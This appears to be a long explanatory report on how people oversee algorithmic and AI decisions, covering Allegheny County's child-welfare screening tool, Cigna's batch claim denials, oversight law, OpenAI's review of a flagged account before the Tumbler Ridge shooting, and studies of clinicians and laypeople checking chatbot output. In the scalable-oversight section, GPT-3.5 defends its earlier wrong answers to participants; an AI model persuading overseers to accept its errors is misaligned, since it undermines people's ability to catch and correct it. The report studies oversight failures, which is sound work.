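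The later investigations suggest that these corrections were sensible. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, and for 15% of the others. However, the social workers who decided whether to open a case worked for the same agency as the hotline staff and may have relied on the same facts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent measure of harm to the child would be.

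Staff could correct a score without noticing that it was wrong, because they had heard the caller and could open the records that the tool had misread. A caseworker who saw three earlier cases on the screen would worry about the family even if the tool had counted none. Although they corrected individual scores, staff do not seem to have discovered the fault in the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered it if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, but that they might then have trusted this summary and stopped opening the records.

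These staff had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had worked without the tool. A county with high staff turnover could eventually lose the people who corrected the faulty scores.

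### Overrides and racial disparities

Cheng and colleagues compared what staff did between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide alone. They assumed that the county would then have investigated every family with a corrected score of 15 or more.

| Share of children in discretionary calls | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone would investigate | 71.0% | 50.9% |
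| Tool would investigate, staff did not | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Tool would not investigate, staff did | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Staff actually investigated | 61.8% | 52.8% |

(The paper's text gives 29.5% instead of 19.5% for white children, but only 19.5% fits its totals.)

The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points with the tool alone, but was 9 points with staff involved. Staff narrowed the gap mostly by closing calls about Black children that the tool alone would have sent to investigation. In the 19 months before the tool was introduced, the gap was 11.3 points.

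The score did not properly account for what the caller was reporting. The allegation was like an omitted branch in the car experiment. The researchers watched a caseworker decide to override a low-risk label because a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine, and an earlier report had made the same claim. In another case, the score was 20, but the caseworker saw no use in an investigation because the child was already in custody. Staff also thought the tool gave too much weight to families' past contact with public services, which is more common among Black families. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a staff member who considered a parent's prison sentence from ten years earlier irrelevant to the present.

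A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better, since the risk to children could differ between the groups. The tool was also better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was trained to predict, but those outcomes are a poor test of the decisions, because foster care and repeat reports depend partly on whether the county investigates. Staff were also trying to judge whether a child was in danger now.

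Cheng and colleagues used a cut-off of 15 because the tool's display labelled scores of 15 and above high risk, and because it would lead to roughly the actual number of investigations. This cut-off produced a larger racial gap than almost any other between 10 and 20, but the gap was smaller with staff involved at every cut-off tested.

Rittenhouse (2026) instead compared decisions with and without the tool, and found that introducing it reduced racial disparities in both investigations and removals from home. An earlier draft listed two of the tool's developers as co-authors. The two findings are compatible, since staff with the tool may treat Black and white families more evenly than either staff or the tool would alone.

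Staff can also discount a score too heavily. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores and seldom changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied on old data and lacked context. These reasons may be good, but caseworkers could give them for any score, including a correct one.

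Allegheny County DHS's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still presents the tool as part of the county's screening process. According to *The Number That Knocks* (2026), by the advocacy group Project Milk Carton, a federal inquiry into possible discrimination against disabled people has been open since 2022 and has published no findings. The group also describes a new $6 million federal programme for child-welfare agencies that want to try predictive tools, including at hotlines.

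### Denials signed in batches

American health insurers handle more than 5 billion claims a year, so they use software to sort them. In 2023, ProPublica reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which compared the treatment on a claim with a list of treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the treatment was not on the list, the software marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed the denial. Internal documents showed that doctors had denied about 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took about ten seconds to sign 50 denials at a time.

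At that speed, all 300,000 denials took 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks of work for one doctor. Doctors could have reviewed a few claims carefully, but not many, because spending two minutes on just 1% of the 300,000 would have used up the whole 100 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that did not use AI, covered common and relatively cheap tests and treatments, and helped to pay doctors faster. It also pointed out that the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. This timing limits the harm to patients' health, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill.

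Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that their health plans and state law entitled them to individual review by a doctor. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed.

The speed shows that doctors did not examine the claims, but not how many denials were wrong. If the list of accepted treatments was accurate, most denials may have been correct under the patients' policies. It is also unclear whether "automation bias" is the right name for what happened, because the company had arranged the work so that nobody needed to look for evidence.

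This question also arises for insurers other than Cigna. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight describes large insurers whose systems produce thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers concentrate on the complex cases, check the rest for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system records a name and a time. Knight writes for CureIS, which has a commercial interest in selling insurers an alternative.

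### Why one group looked and the other did not

In both systems, following the software was easier than departing from it.

| | To follow the software | To depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny, call labelled mandatory | Send the family for investigation | A supervisor closes the call and documents why |
| Cigna, claim marked for denial | Sign the batch | Take the claim out of the batch, open the patient's records and find grounds to pay |

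A doctor who wanted to pay one claim in a batch of 50 would have had to do more work on it than on the other 49 together. Even five minutes of reading would take 250 times as long as the average of 1.2 seconds. But effort alone cannot explain the contrast, because overriding a mandatory label in Allegheny was also deliberately inconvenient, and staff still did it in about a third of cases.

The more important difference is what the reviewers already knew when they received the recommendation. The caseworker had spoken to the caller, read the records and formed a view, so disagreeing with the score took no further research. A Cigna doctor started with a marked claim and no view about the patient, and had to open the file to find out whether there was anything to disagree with. The medical students in the prescribing experiment were in between. They could see the patient's details on the screen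 but had to look up the drugs.

The number of cases also limited how much anyone could check. Giving each of Cigna's 300,000 denials five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers. That is about 15 seconds per answer, 12 times as long as Cigna's doctors had for each claim. Many participants tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating.

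The two groups learned of their mistakes in different ways. If Allegheny staff investigate a family unnecessarily, a colleague visits the home and finds no reason to open a case. If they wrongly close a call, someone may report the child again to the same office. The insurer learns of a wrong denial only if the patient appeals, and ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of people to do so. Suppose that 30,000 of the 300,000 denials were wrong and that those patients appealed at the same rate. Cigna would learn of about 1,500 of those mistakes.

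The employers' interests may also have mattered. Each investigation takes staff time, so the county has a reason to welcome well-founded overrides of the mandatory label. An insurer keeps the money when it denies a claim, but if a doctor's review overturns the denial, it has to pay for the doctor's time as well as the claim.

Faas and colleagues take four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (they must not be exhausted, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. Cigna's doctors had the power, on paper, to refuse a denial, but they could not learn enough about a claim in 1.2 seconds to recognise a problem. Comparing Cigna's system with the child-welfare one is not an experiment, and the two differ in other ways as well. A mismatch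 between two codes is often much simpler to assess than the safety of a child, so some of the haste may have been justified.

### What the law requires of reviewers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

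Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it until no later than December 2027 for uses such as decisions about public benefits, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of these requirements. Learning about it only partly protected students in the flight simulator, and training in AI did not prevent doctors from following errors planted in ChatGPT's output. The requirement that people can reverse an output is more concrete, but Cigna's doctors could presumably have reversed outputs too. Article 14 sets no minimum review time and no limit on the number of cases per reviewer.

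Arizona's HB 2175 has been in force since July 2026. As Knight describes it, the law requires a medical director to individually review a claim or treatment request before a health plan denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. Signing off on 50 denials as a batch would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

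Arizona's rule also applies whether the recommendation comes from a language model, a spreadsheet or a colleague, so applying it doesn't require deciding what counts as AI. A law limited to AI systems might well not cover a simple list of matching codes, and Cigna says its software was not AI.

The law makes denying a claim on medical grounds more work than paying it, where before it was less. An insurer can still pay a claim automatically, but a medical denial now takes a doctor's time. If the insurer has too few doctors, paying may be its cheapest lawful option. It could also look for other grounds for denial, such as a missing document or a wrong billing code, which don't involve a judgement about medical necessity.

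Enforcement depends on records. Knight writes that most health plans can show that someone looked at a claim, but far fewer can reproduce the data, rules and recommendation that the reviewer saw. A log with a name and a time would look the same after a careful review as after an instant one, unless it also recorded when the doctor opened the file and how long it stayed open.

### Can required oversight make things worse?

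The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that such laws can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect, because they follow wrong advice, reject right advice and rarely improve on the algorithm overall. He also argues that the promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed tool and to blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. An agency that could not defend letting software decide alone may find it easy to defend the same software if a person signs off on its decisions.

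Cigna is a private company, but its case fits the second step well. The doctor's signature let Cigna treat each denial as a medical decision, although the software had in effect made it.

Allegheny partly answers the first step. Its staff corrected many wrong scores in real cases. If the tool had decided alone, these errors would have been worse and the racial gap larger. But this result may depend on conditions that are hard to preserve, such as access to the original records and experience of working without the tool.

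Another reply is that poor oversight calls for better working conditions, not for giving up on review because some reviewers have no time to do it. Faas and colleagues take this view when they treat oversight as a job that employers and designers can improve. Green could accept much of this, since he does not propose to let algorithms decide alone. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before they adopt the algorithm.

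This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, but evidence gathered before a launch can go out of date. A trial in Allegheny in 2016 would have tested staff who had all learned to screen calls without a score. It would have provided little evidence about how their successors would use the tool, or about a database fault nobody had yet discovered.

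## Flagged chatbot conversations: OpenAI's reviewers and clinical judgement

OpenAI staff who thought a ChatGPT user was dangerous had to persuade senior managers before anyone told the police, much as Cigna's doctors had to do extra work to stop a denial. In June 2025, some staff tried to persuade managers to report one user and failed. On 10 February 2026, that user, an 18-year-old from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the town's secondary school, and then herself.

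### The review in June 2025

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), outlines the review in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, describes the staff debate.

1. Over several days, the user described scenarios involving gun violence, and an automated system flagged the account.
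2. Human reviewers considered whether the account broke OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer it to the police.
3. About a dozen employees discussed the case. Some saw the messages as a sign of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police.
4. The managers decided that the case did not meet the threshold for a referral.
5. OpenAI banned the account and did not contact the police.

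Lawsuits by victims' families and survivors add claims that no court has tested. *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the suits' claims that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" and that company leaders vetoed the safety team's recommendation. The suits also claim that the decision lay with OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Another executive, Jason Kwon, says that is false. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm.

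Nothing published about this review shows automation bias. The system flagged the conversations, people discussed what the user had written, and the company did less than some of them wanted. Someone who trusted the flag too much would have been more likely to call the police. The case doesn't clearly show under-reliance either, because as far as is publicly known, the flag triggered a human review and did not recommend a police report. The software could still have influenced the reviewers in subtler ways, for example by showing them only some of the messages, but OpenAI has not published what they saw.

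### Criteria and the default path

After the attack, OpenAI explained its threshold to a Canadian broadcaster. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the activity had to indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Six days later, O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The second version is stricter, because a user who owns a gun and writes about wanting to kill people may be a risk without having planned anything. It is unclear which version the reviewers used.

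The attack came eight months after the ban, so if "imminent" means within days or weeks, the managers may have been right that the danger was not imminent. But published accounts mention only two responses, a ban and a police report. If those were the only options, the process had none for a threat that was credible but not imminent, such as asking an outside threat assessor for an opinion or reviewing the case again after a few weeks. The ban made later checks harder because it closed the account OpenAI knew about. The user had a second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public.

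OpenAI's default was not to report, so employees who wanted to call the police had to convince their managers, while those who disagreed didn't have to do anything. Allegheny County set the opposite default for its highest-scoring families, since a supervisor who wanted to close such a call had to document the reasons. Under a similar rule at OpenAI, a case that a reviewer recommended reporting would have gone to the police unless a manager recorded a reason to stop it. The managers might still have stopped this report, but the company would then have had a written reason to check later.

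O'Leary's letter describes changes to the criteria. OpenAI had begun working with mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts several months earlier, before the attack. The criteria now allow for users who may be about to commit violence but do not discuss the target, means and timing in the chat. Mental-health and behavioural experts also help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

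This implies that the old criteria called for all three details, or at least gave them a lot of weight. One of them may have been present, since Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a magazine report that the user had discussed an attack on a famous, real shopping mall.

Requiring several details at once can exclude most of the dangerous users. In an example with invented figures, 100 users are planning an attack and 100,000 harmless users write about violence, perhaps for a novel. Each planner has a 50% chance of mentioning each of the three details, and each harmless user has a 10% chance. The chances are independent.

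| Details required for a referral | Planners referred (of 100) | Harmless users referred (of 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 12.5 | 100 |
| At least two | 50 | 2,800 |
| At least one | 87.5 | 27,100 |

Requiring two details instead of three catches four times as many planners, but adds 72 false reports for each additional planner caught. The real numbers are unknown, and someone who mentions a date is probably more likely to mention a place too. Reviewers who consider the whole conversation might do better than any rule that counts details.

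OpenAI seems to have changed the evidence it accepts more than the standard itself, because O'Leary still describes the threshold for a referral as an "imminent and credible risk". She did not say what evidence is now enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) points out that the changes are voluntary, that Canada has no law requiring AI companies to report threats, and that managers could still overrule their reviewers.

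New criteria also don't affect old cases unless someone reopens them. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account "if it were discovered today", but did not mention searching accounts the company had already banned. Such a search could find other users whom staff had worried about but management had decided not to report.

### The case for a high threshold

OpenAI told CityNews that it tries not to over-enforce its policies because unannounced police visits to people's homes can cause distress and reports raise privacy concerns. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026), an interview with the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, also cautions that automatic reporting is more complicated than it sounds.

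People write about violence for many harmless reasons, such as inventing stories, playing games or venting anger. Some want help with unwanted thoughts of hurting others, which horrify them. They might stop asking a chatbot for help if they expected it to report them. How often a low threshold for reporting would have this effect is unknown, and the harm would not show up in any count of police reports.

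The number of users also makes review difficult. Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, cite OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. Spending five minutes on each person would take reviewers 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time staff. Threats to others may be much less common than suicidal statements, but attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector would mostly flag people who are not going to attack anyone. Police who received thousands of such reports might take each one less seriously.

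These arguments apply mainly to police reports and are weaker against sending more cases to an expert inside or outside the company. Expert review would cost money and reduce privacy somewhat, but it would not send police to anyone's home. Company staff have already read the conversations by the time reviewers debate a referral, so some privacy has already been lost. A police report goes further because it gives the conversations to people who can search a home or make an arrest.

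### Judging the decision in hindsight

As in William Mead's case, knowing the outcome makes the warning signs look clearer. But the employees who urged a police report in June 2025 could not have known the outcome. About a dozen people discussed the account, which also suggests that it stood out from routine bans.

But the public learned of their debate only because of the attack. Suppose staff had also urged reports about 50 other users, none of whom hurt anyone. Their recommendations would have been right once in 51 cases, and nobody outside the company would have heard about the other 50. Outsiders can't tell whether the managers dismissed an exceptional case or treated it like many similar ones. They would need to know how many accounts OpenAI banned for violent content that year, how many of those staff wanted to report and how many the company did report.

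OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today has the same weakness, because it was made after the attack. The company could run a fairer test by mixing these conversations with those of other banned users and asking experts who don't know the outcomes which ones they would refer. Publicity about the case is making that test harder, because more experts would recognise the conversations.

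It is also unclear whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police would have had to interpret the same messages, although they could have compared them with other information and visited the home. The Next Web accepts that nobody can know what the police would have done.

### The lawsuits

By November 2026, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 41 lawsuits from families, survivors, the school district and the provincial government over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Altman had apologised in April for not alerting the police. The province is also seeking a court order to change how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

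Weichel (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, that OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in the review worked in California. McIntyre reports that in November the company asked the judge to dismiss all the suits, arguing that the US constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech and that OpenAI had no duty to warn the police.

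One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, argued that OpenAI had a duty to warn. He cited a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and argued that ChatGPT had played a similar role for some users. OpenAI's lawyers answered that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Even for therapists, California's statute applies only when a patient communicates a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The violence need not be imminent, but because the victim must be identifiable, a therapist who read the same messages might not have had a legal duty to act either.

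No court has decided whether OpenAI was negligent. The judge has ordered the release of the chat logs with limited redactions on 8 December 2026, according to Global News. The logs should show what the user wrote, but not how the reviewers reasoned or how many similar accounts they saw that month. OpenAI is challenging in court an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about its policies and practices (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The future of the province's own suit is uncertain after a change of government. The departing attorney general called on her successors to continue it (CityNews, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’*, 2026).

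### What a suicide scale asks

OpenAI now consults mental-health experts on difficult cases, and such experts often use structured tools. One of the best known is the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. Its short version covers six points:

1. Has the person wished to be dead?
2. Have they thought about killing themselves?
3. Have they thought about how they might do it?
4. Have they had some intention of acting on these thoughts?
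5. Have they started to work out a plan that they intend to carry out?
6. Have they done anything, or prepared to do anything, to end their life?

Someone who answers "no" to the second question skips to the sixth. A "yes" to the fourth or fifth, or to the sixth for the past three months, usually counts as high risk. The scale treats intention and past behaviour as separate warning signs, so a person with no plan can still count as high risk, unlike under a rule that looks for a complete plan.

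The scale depends on someone asking its questions. A clinician can do that, but a reviewer reading a chat log has only what the user happened to say. Bentley and colleagues found that chatbots often fail to ask. They asked clinicians to rate simulated conversations between chatbots and users with different levels of suicide risk. In 53% of the ratings of whether the chatbot had clarified the risk, the clinicians judged its behaviour potentially very harmful because it had not checked whether the user was suicidal or unsafe.

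People do not always answer direct questions truthfully either. Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, notes in his column *Chatbot Safety* that most people who die by suicide while in treatment deny suicidal intent when asked.

Predictions from these tools are therefore weak. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter and colleagues, 2017) pooled studies of suicide-risk scales and found that about 5.5% of the people rated high risk later died by suicide. Most people in these studies were patients already at raised risk, so the figure for chatbot users would probably be lower. NICE, England's health guidance body, advises clinicians not to use such scales to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. A scale can still help a clinician remember what to ask.

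### Structured assessment of violence

The Columbia scale does not cover violence towards others, which many clinicians assess using structured professional judgement. A common example of this method is the HCR-20, a list of 20 factors. Ten concern the person's history, such as earlier violence. Five concern their current mental state, and five concern their future circumstances, such as where they will live and who will support them.

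The assessor rates each factor, then considers which ones matter for this person and imagines how violence might come about. They use this to reach an overall judgement, rather than just adding up the ratings, and to plan how to reduce the risk. Several moderate concerns can therefore amount to a serious one, which the separate yes-or-no questions in William Mead's 111 call did not allow.

These assessments predict violence better than suicide scales predict suicide, but they still produce many false alarms. Fazel and colleagues combined results from 73 groups, mainly of offenders and psychiatric patients, in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (2012). Typically, 41% of those judged at moderate or high risk went on to commit violence, and 91% of those judged at low risk did not. Almost a quarter of everyone in the review offended again. That share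 would be far smaller among ordinary chatbot users, so a higher proportion of the alarms would be false.

Specialists in preventing targeted attacks also look for behaviours such as "leakage", in which people reveal a wish to harm themselves or others before they act. Mother Jones (2026) reports that mass shooters often do this on social media, and that the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. A threat assessor might have seen the ChatGPT conversations as leakage even if they mentioned no date or weapon. But most people who write about violence never attack anyone, so leakage is usually a reason to find out more.

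An expert may help most by finding out more about the user, but this is difficult inside a chatbot company. O'Leary stressed that OpenAI had judged the account on what it could see at the time. CityNews reports that the user had also lost an account on the gaming platform Roblox after using it in a game involving a shooting spree, and had posted elsewhere about psychotic breaks and her interest in mass shooters. Someone who saw all of this together would have had much stronger evidence than someone who saw only the chats. An expert hired by OpenAI has the same chat log as the other reviewers and cannot interview the user's family or school, so would have to leave many items on the HCR-20 blank.

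### How far clinicians agree about chatbot conversations

If clinicians decide difficult cases, it matters whether they would agree with each other. Most of the available evidence on this agreement comes from tests of chatbots. The health company Spring Health developed VERA-MH, a test in which one AI system plays a user who may be suicidal and another scores the chatbot's replies. To check the AI's scores, the company asked its own clinicians to score the same conversations.

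In the first attempt, described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), 15 clinicians rated 75 conversations on five points, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and responded appropriately. Two clinicians who read the same conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time. Belli and colleagues attributed this to limited training and unclear distinctions between the categories.

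Bentley and colleagues then tried again with a revised rubric, training sessions and only six clinicians. Three of them independently rated each of 90 conversations on five points. Comparing their ratings two at a time gave 1,350 pairs, and the two ratings differed in 229 of them (17%).

Some of the agreement would have occurred by chance. A measure called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

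alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the clinicians had assigned the same mix of ratings at random, about 72% of the pairs would have differed. Alpha here is 1 − (229 ÷ 1,350) ÷ 0.722, or 0.77.

Still, in 63 of the 229, one clinician thought the chatbot had followed best practice and the other saw a high potential for harm. The rubric may make such wide gaps more likely, because a single serious fault is enough for the worst rating. Two clinicians who agreed about nearly everything in a reply could give it opposite ratings because they disagreed about one sentence.

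Other projects found less agreement. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten clinicians review 30 simulated conversations with teenagers, with three clinicians for each conversation. Agreement among the three (alpha) was 0.55. Much of the disagreement was about whether a safety criterion applied. The clinicians also struggled to agree on how far a chatbot should ask about risks the teenager had not mentioned, since asking could introduce new worries. Their discussions led them to describe the "ground truth of clinical safety" as quite subjective.

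In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning individual chatbot replies were. Their agreement was only 0.31 on a similar scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If half the replies were desirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and correcting for that would give about 0.42 to 0.54.

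| Source | Clinicians | Same rating | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belli and colleagues | 15 | 43% | not reported |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 | 83% | 0.77 |
| Mock and colleagues | 10 | not reported | 0.55 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 27 | not reported | 0.31 |
| OpenAI | not reported here | 71–77% | about 0.42–0.54 (estimate) |

The studies used different scales and conversations, and Weilnhammer and colleagues used a different statistic, so small differences between the rows mean little. The rise from 43% to 83% is easier to interpret because the same company ran both rounds with versions of the same rubric.

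### Agreement and correctness

In the second VERA-MH round, the rubric had fewer categories, and clinicians worked through it using a form with 30 specific items. They practised together beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The group was also smaller and more senior, and its members may have had more similar views from the start. These changes can all raise agreement without making clinicians better at recognising danger.

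If reviewers refer a user only when the chat contains a target, a means and a date, they should agree almost perfectly, because anyone can check for these details. But in the example with invented figures, they would still miss 87.5% of the people planning an attack. A more flexible standard could catch more of them but would leave more room for disagreement. OpenAI's new criteria may therefore make its reviewers less consistent even if their decisions improve.

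The same caution applies to AI judges. In VERA-MH's first round, the AI judge rated 88% of the chatbot's behaviour as best practice, while the clinicians rated 46% that way. In the second round, the AI judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority rating was 0.81, slightly above the clinicians' agreement with each other, which was 0.77. That does not make it better than a clinician, because a majority of three evens out individual differences and so is easier to agree with than a single person. When Bentley and colleagues treated the AI as one more rater alongside the clinicians, agreement was 0.76.

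High overall agreement can also hide missed cases. The clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm" in 106 ratings, and the four AI judges matched between 77% and 85% of these. Bentley and colleagues acknowledged that the judges needed to miss fewer of them. In SAFE-Teen, the chosen judge matched the clinicians' majority 91% of the time, but most of those matches were on criteria that did not apply to the conversation. On the 58 replies that both the judge and the majority scored, alpha was 0.66.

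Weilnhammer and colleagues found that an AI judge's ratings correlated more strongly with individual clinicians' ratings (0.49) than the clinicians' ratings did with each other (0.41). They concluded that the judge was at least as reliable as an independent clinician. But reliability is about consistency, and a judge that makes the same mistake every time can be very consistent. If clinicians share the mistake, comparing the judge with them won't reveal it.

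### The chatbot's reply and the user's danger

Nearly all these ratings concern whether the chatbot responded well, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had to decide whether the user was dangerous. A chatbot can respond perfectly to someone who is about to commit violence, so ratings of its responses do not measure how dangerous the user is.

In an evaluation of the mental-health chatbot Ash, clinicians found 80 conversations with suicide or self-harm risk that the product's own classifier had missed. Insel notes that the chatbot still gave an appropriate crisis response in 77 of them. A reviewer would therefore count three failures when checking the chatbot's replies, but 80 when checking whether the classifier had flagged users at risk.

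Bentley and colleagues also asked about the user. Five of the clinicians read the transcripts, without being able to ask questions, and judged how suicidal each simulated user was. Their answers matched the level the designers had intended in 149 of 208 ratings (72%). In 53 of the other 59, the clinician chose a lower level. The clinicians may have underestimated the risk, or the AI playing the user may not have expressed it clearly. The study was limited to suicide, and it compared the ratings with intended risk levels rather than real outcomes.

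No published study seems to have had a company's reviewers judge the same conversations as clinicians or threat assessors. To separate the effect of expertise from that of the criteria, such a study would need both groups to use OpenAI's threshold and a clinical tool, without knowing what the users later did.

Without that evidence, it would be a mistake to assume that experts would have called the police about this user. In telephone triage, clinicians usually recommended less urgent care than call handlers did. Some of OpenAI's staff also already wanted to report the user in June 2025. Adding experts would not have changed the outcome if managers could overrule them too, and O'Leary's letter does not specify who makes the final decision when an expert recommends a referral.

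## People checking answers and labels written by AI

OpenAI's reviewers judged what a user had written. Other reviewers check material that an AI has produced, such as answers to legal questions, labels or software. They can see the whole output, but may not know enough to recognise a mistake or may have too much to read.

### Answers the reviewer could not have written

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways people can supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on this problem in *Confirmation bias*. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, so few participants would know the answers. Each question had two options. The AI answered exactly three-quarters of the questions correctly, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

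In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave an initial answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They could not use other sources. Because GPT-3.5 tended to defend its earlier mistakes, the instructions suggested ways to test it, such as restarting the conversation and asking the question differently.

Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the AI alone scored 75%. The table groups the final answers by whether the AI had answered the same question correctly when the researchers asked it beforehand. Some of the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

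| Participant's final answer | AI right beforehand | AI wrong beforehand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | about 473 (82%) | 72 (38%) | about 545 (71%) |
| Wrong | about 103 | 120 | about 223 |
| Total | 576 | 192 | 768 |

As a group, the participants got 72 questions right that the AI had got wrong, but got about 103 wrong that it had got right. They would have done better by always giving the AI's original answer. They also accepted some of its wrong answers, so they relied on it both too much and too little.

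The 72 successes also overstate how well people caught mistakes. In 20 of them, the AI had changed its mind and supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant had clicked the wrong option by accident, known the answer already, broken the rules or learned nothing useful. That leaves 40 of 192 wrong answers, or 21%, that people overturned by questioning the AI. (The AI may also have changed its mind in the other direction, which would explain some of the 103 losses.)

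Half the participants first read two arguments written by the AI, one for each option. They moved less towards the AI's answer and were more often right when the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but they did not improve significantly more between their first and final answers. Their stated probabilities were less accurate, probably because they had become less sure of an AI that was usually right.

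### Twenty minutes of research

People had more time and better sources in the second experiment. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers recorded how likely they thought each option was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

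The freelancers with the extra questions averaged 73%, and those without them averaged 74%. Again, neither group beat the AI's 75%. The extra questions made people less willing to accept the AI's answers when they were right, but not when they were wrong. The quality of the questions may be part of the reason. When the AI was wrong, experts thought only 28 of its 72 suggested questions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

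After their research, people were on average more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This happened even in a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. It isn't automation bias as defined here, because people did search for evidence. For example, an AI's explanation of a contract dispute might describe four legal rules correctly and misapply a fifth. Someone who looks up the first four will trust the answer more, even though the answer depends on the fifth.

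Another possibility is that these questions mislead anyone who researches them. If most websites repeat the misconception that misled GPT-4, an unbiased search would also make people more confident in the wrong answer. A comparison with people who researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answer could help separate the two explanations.

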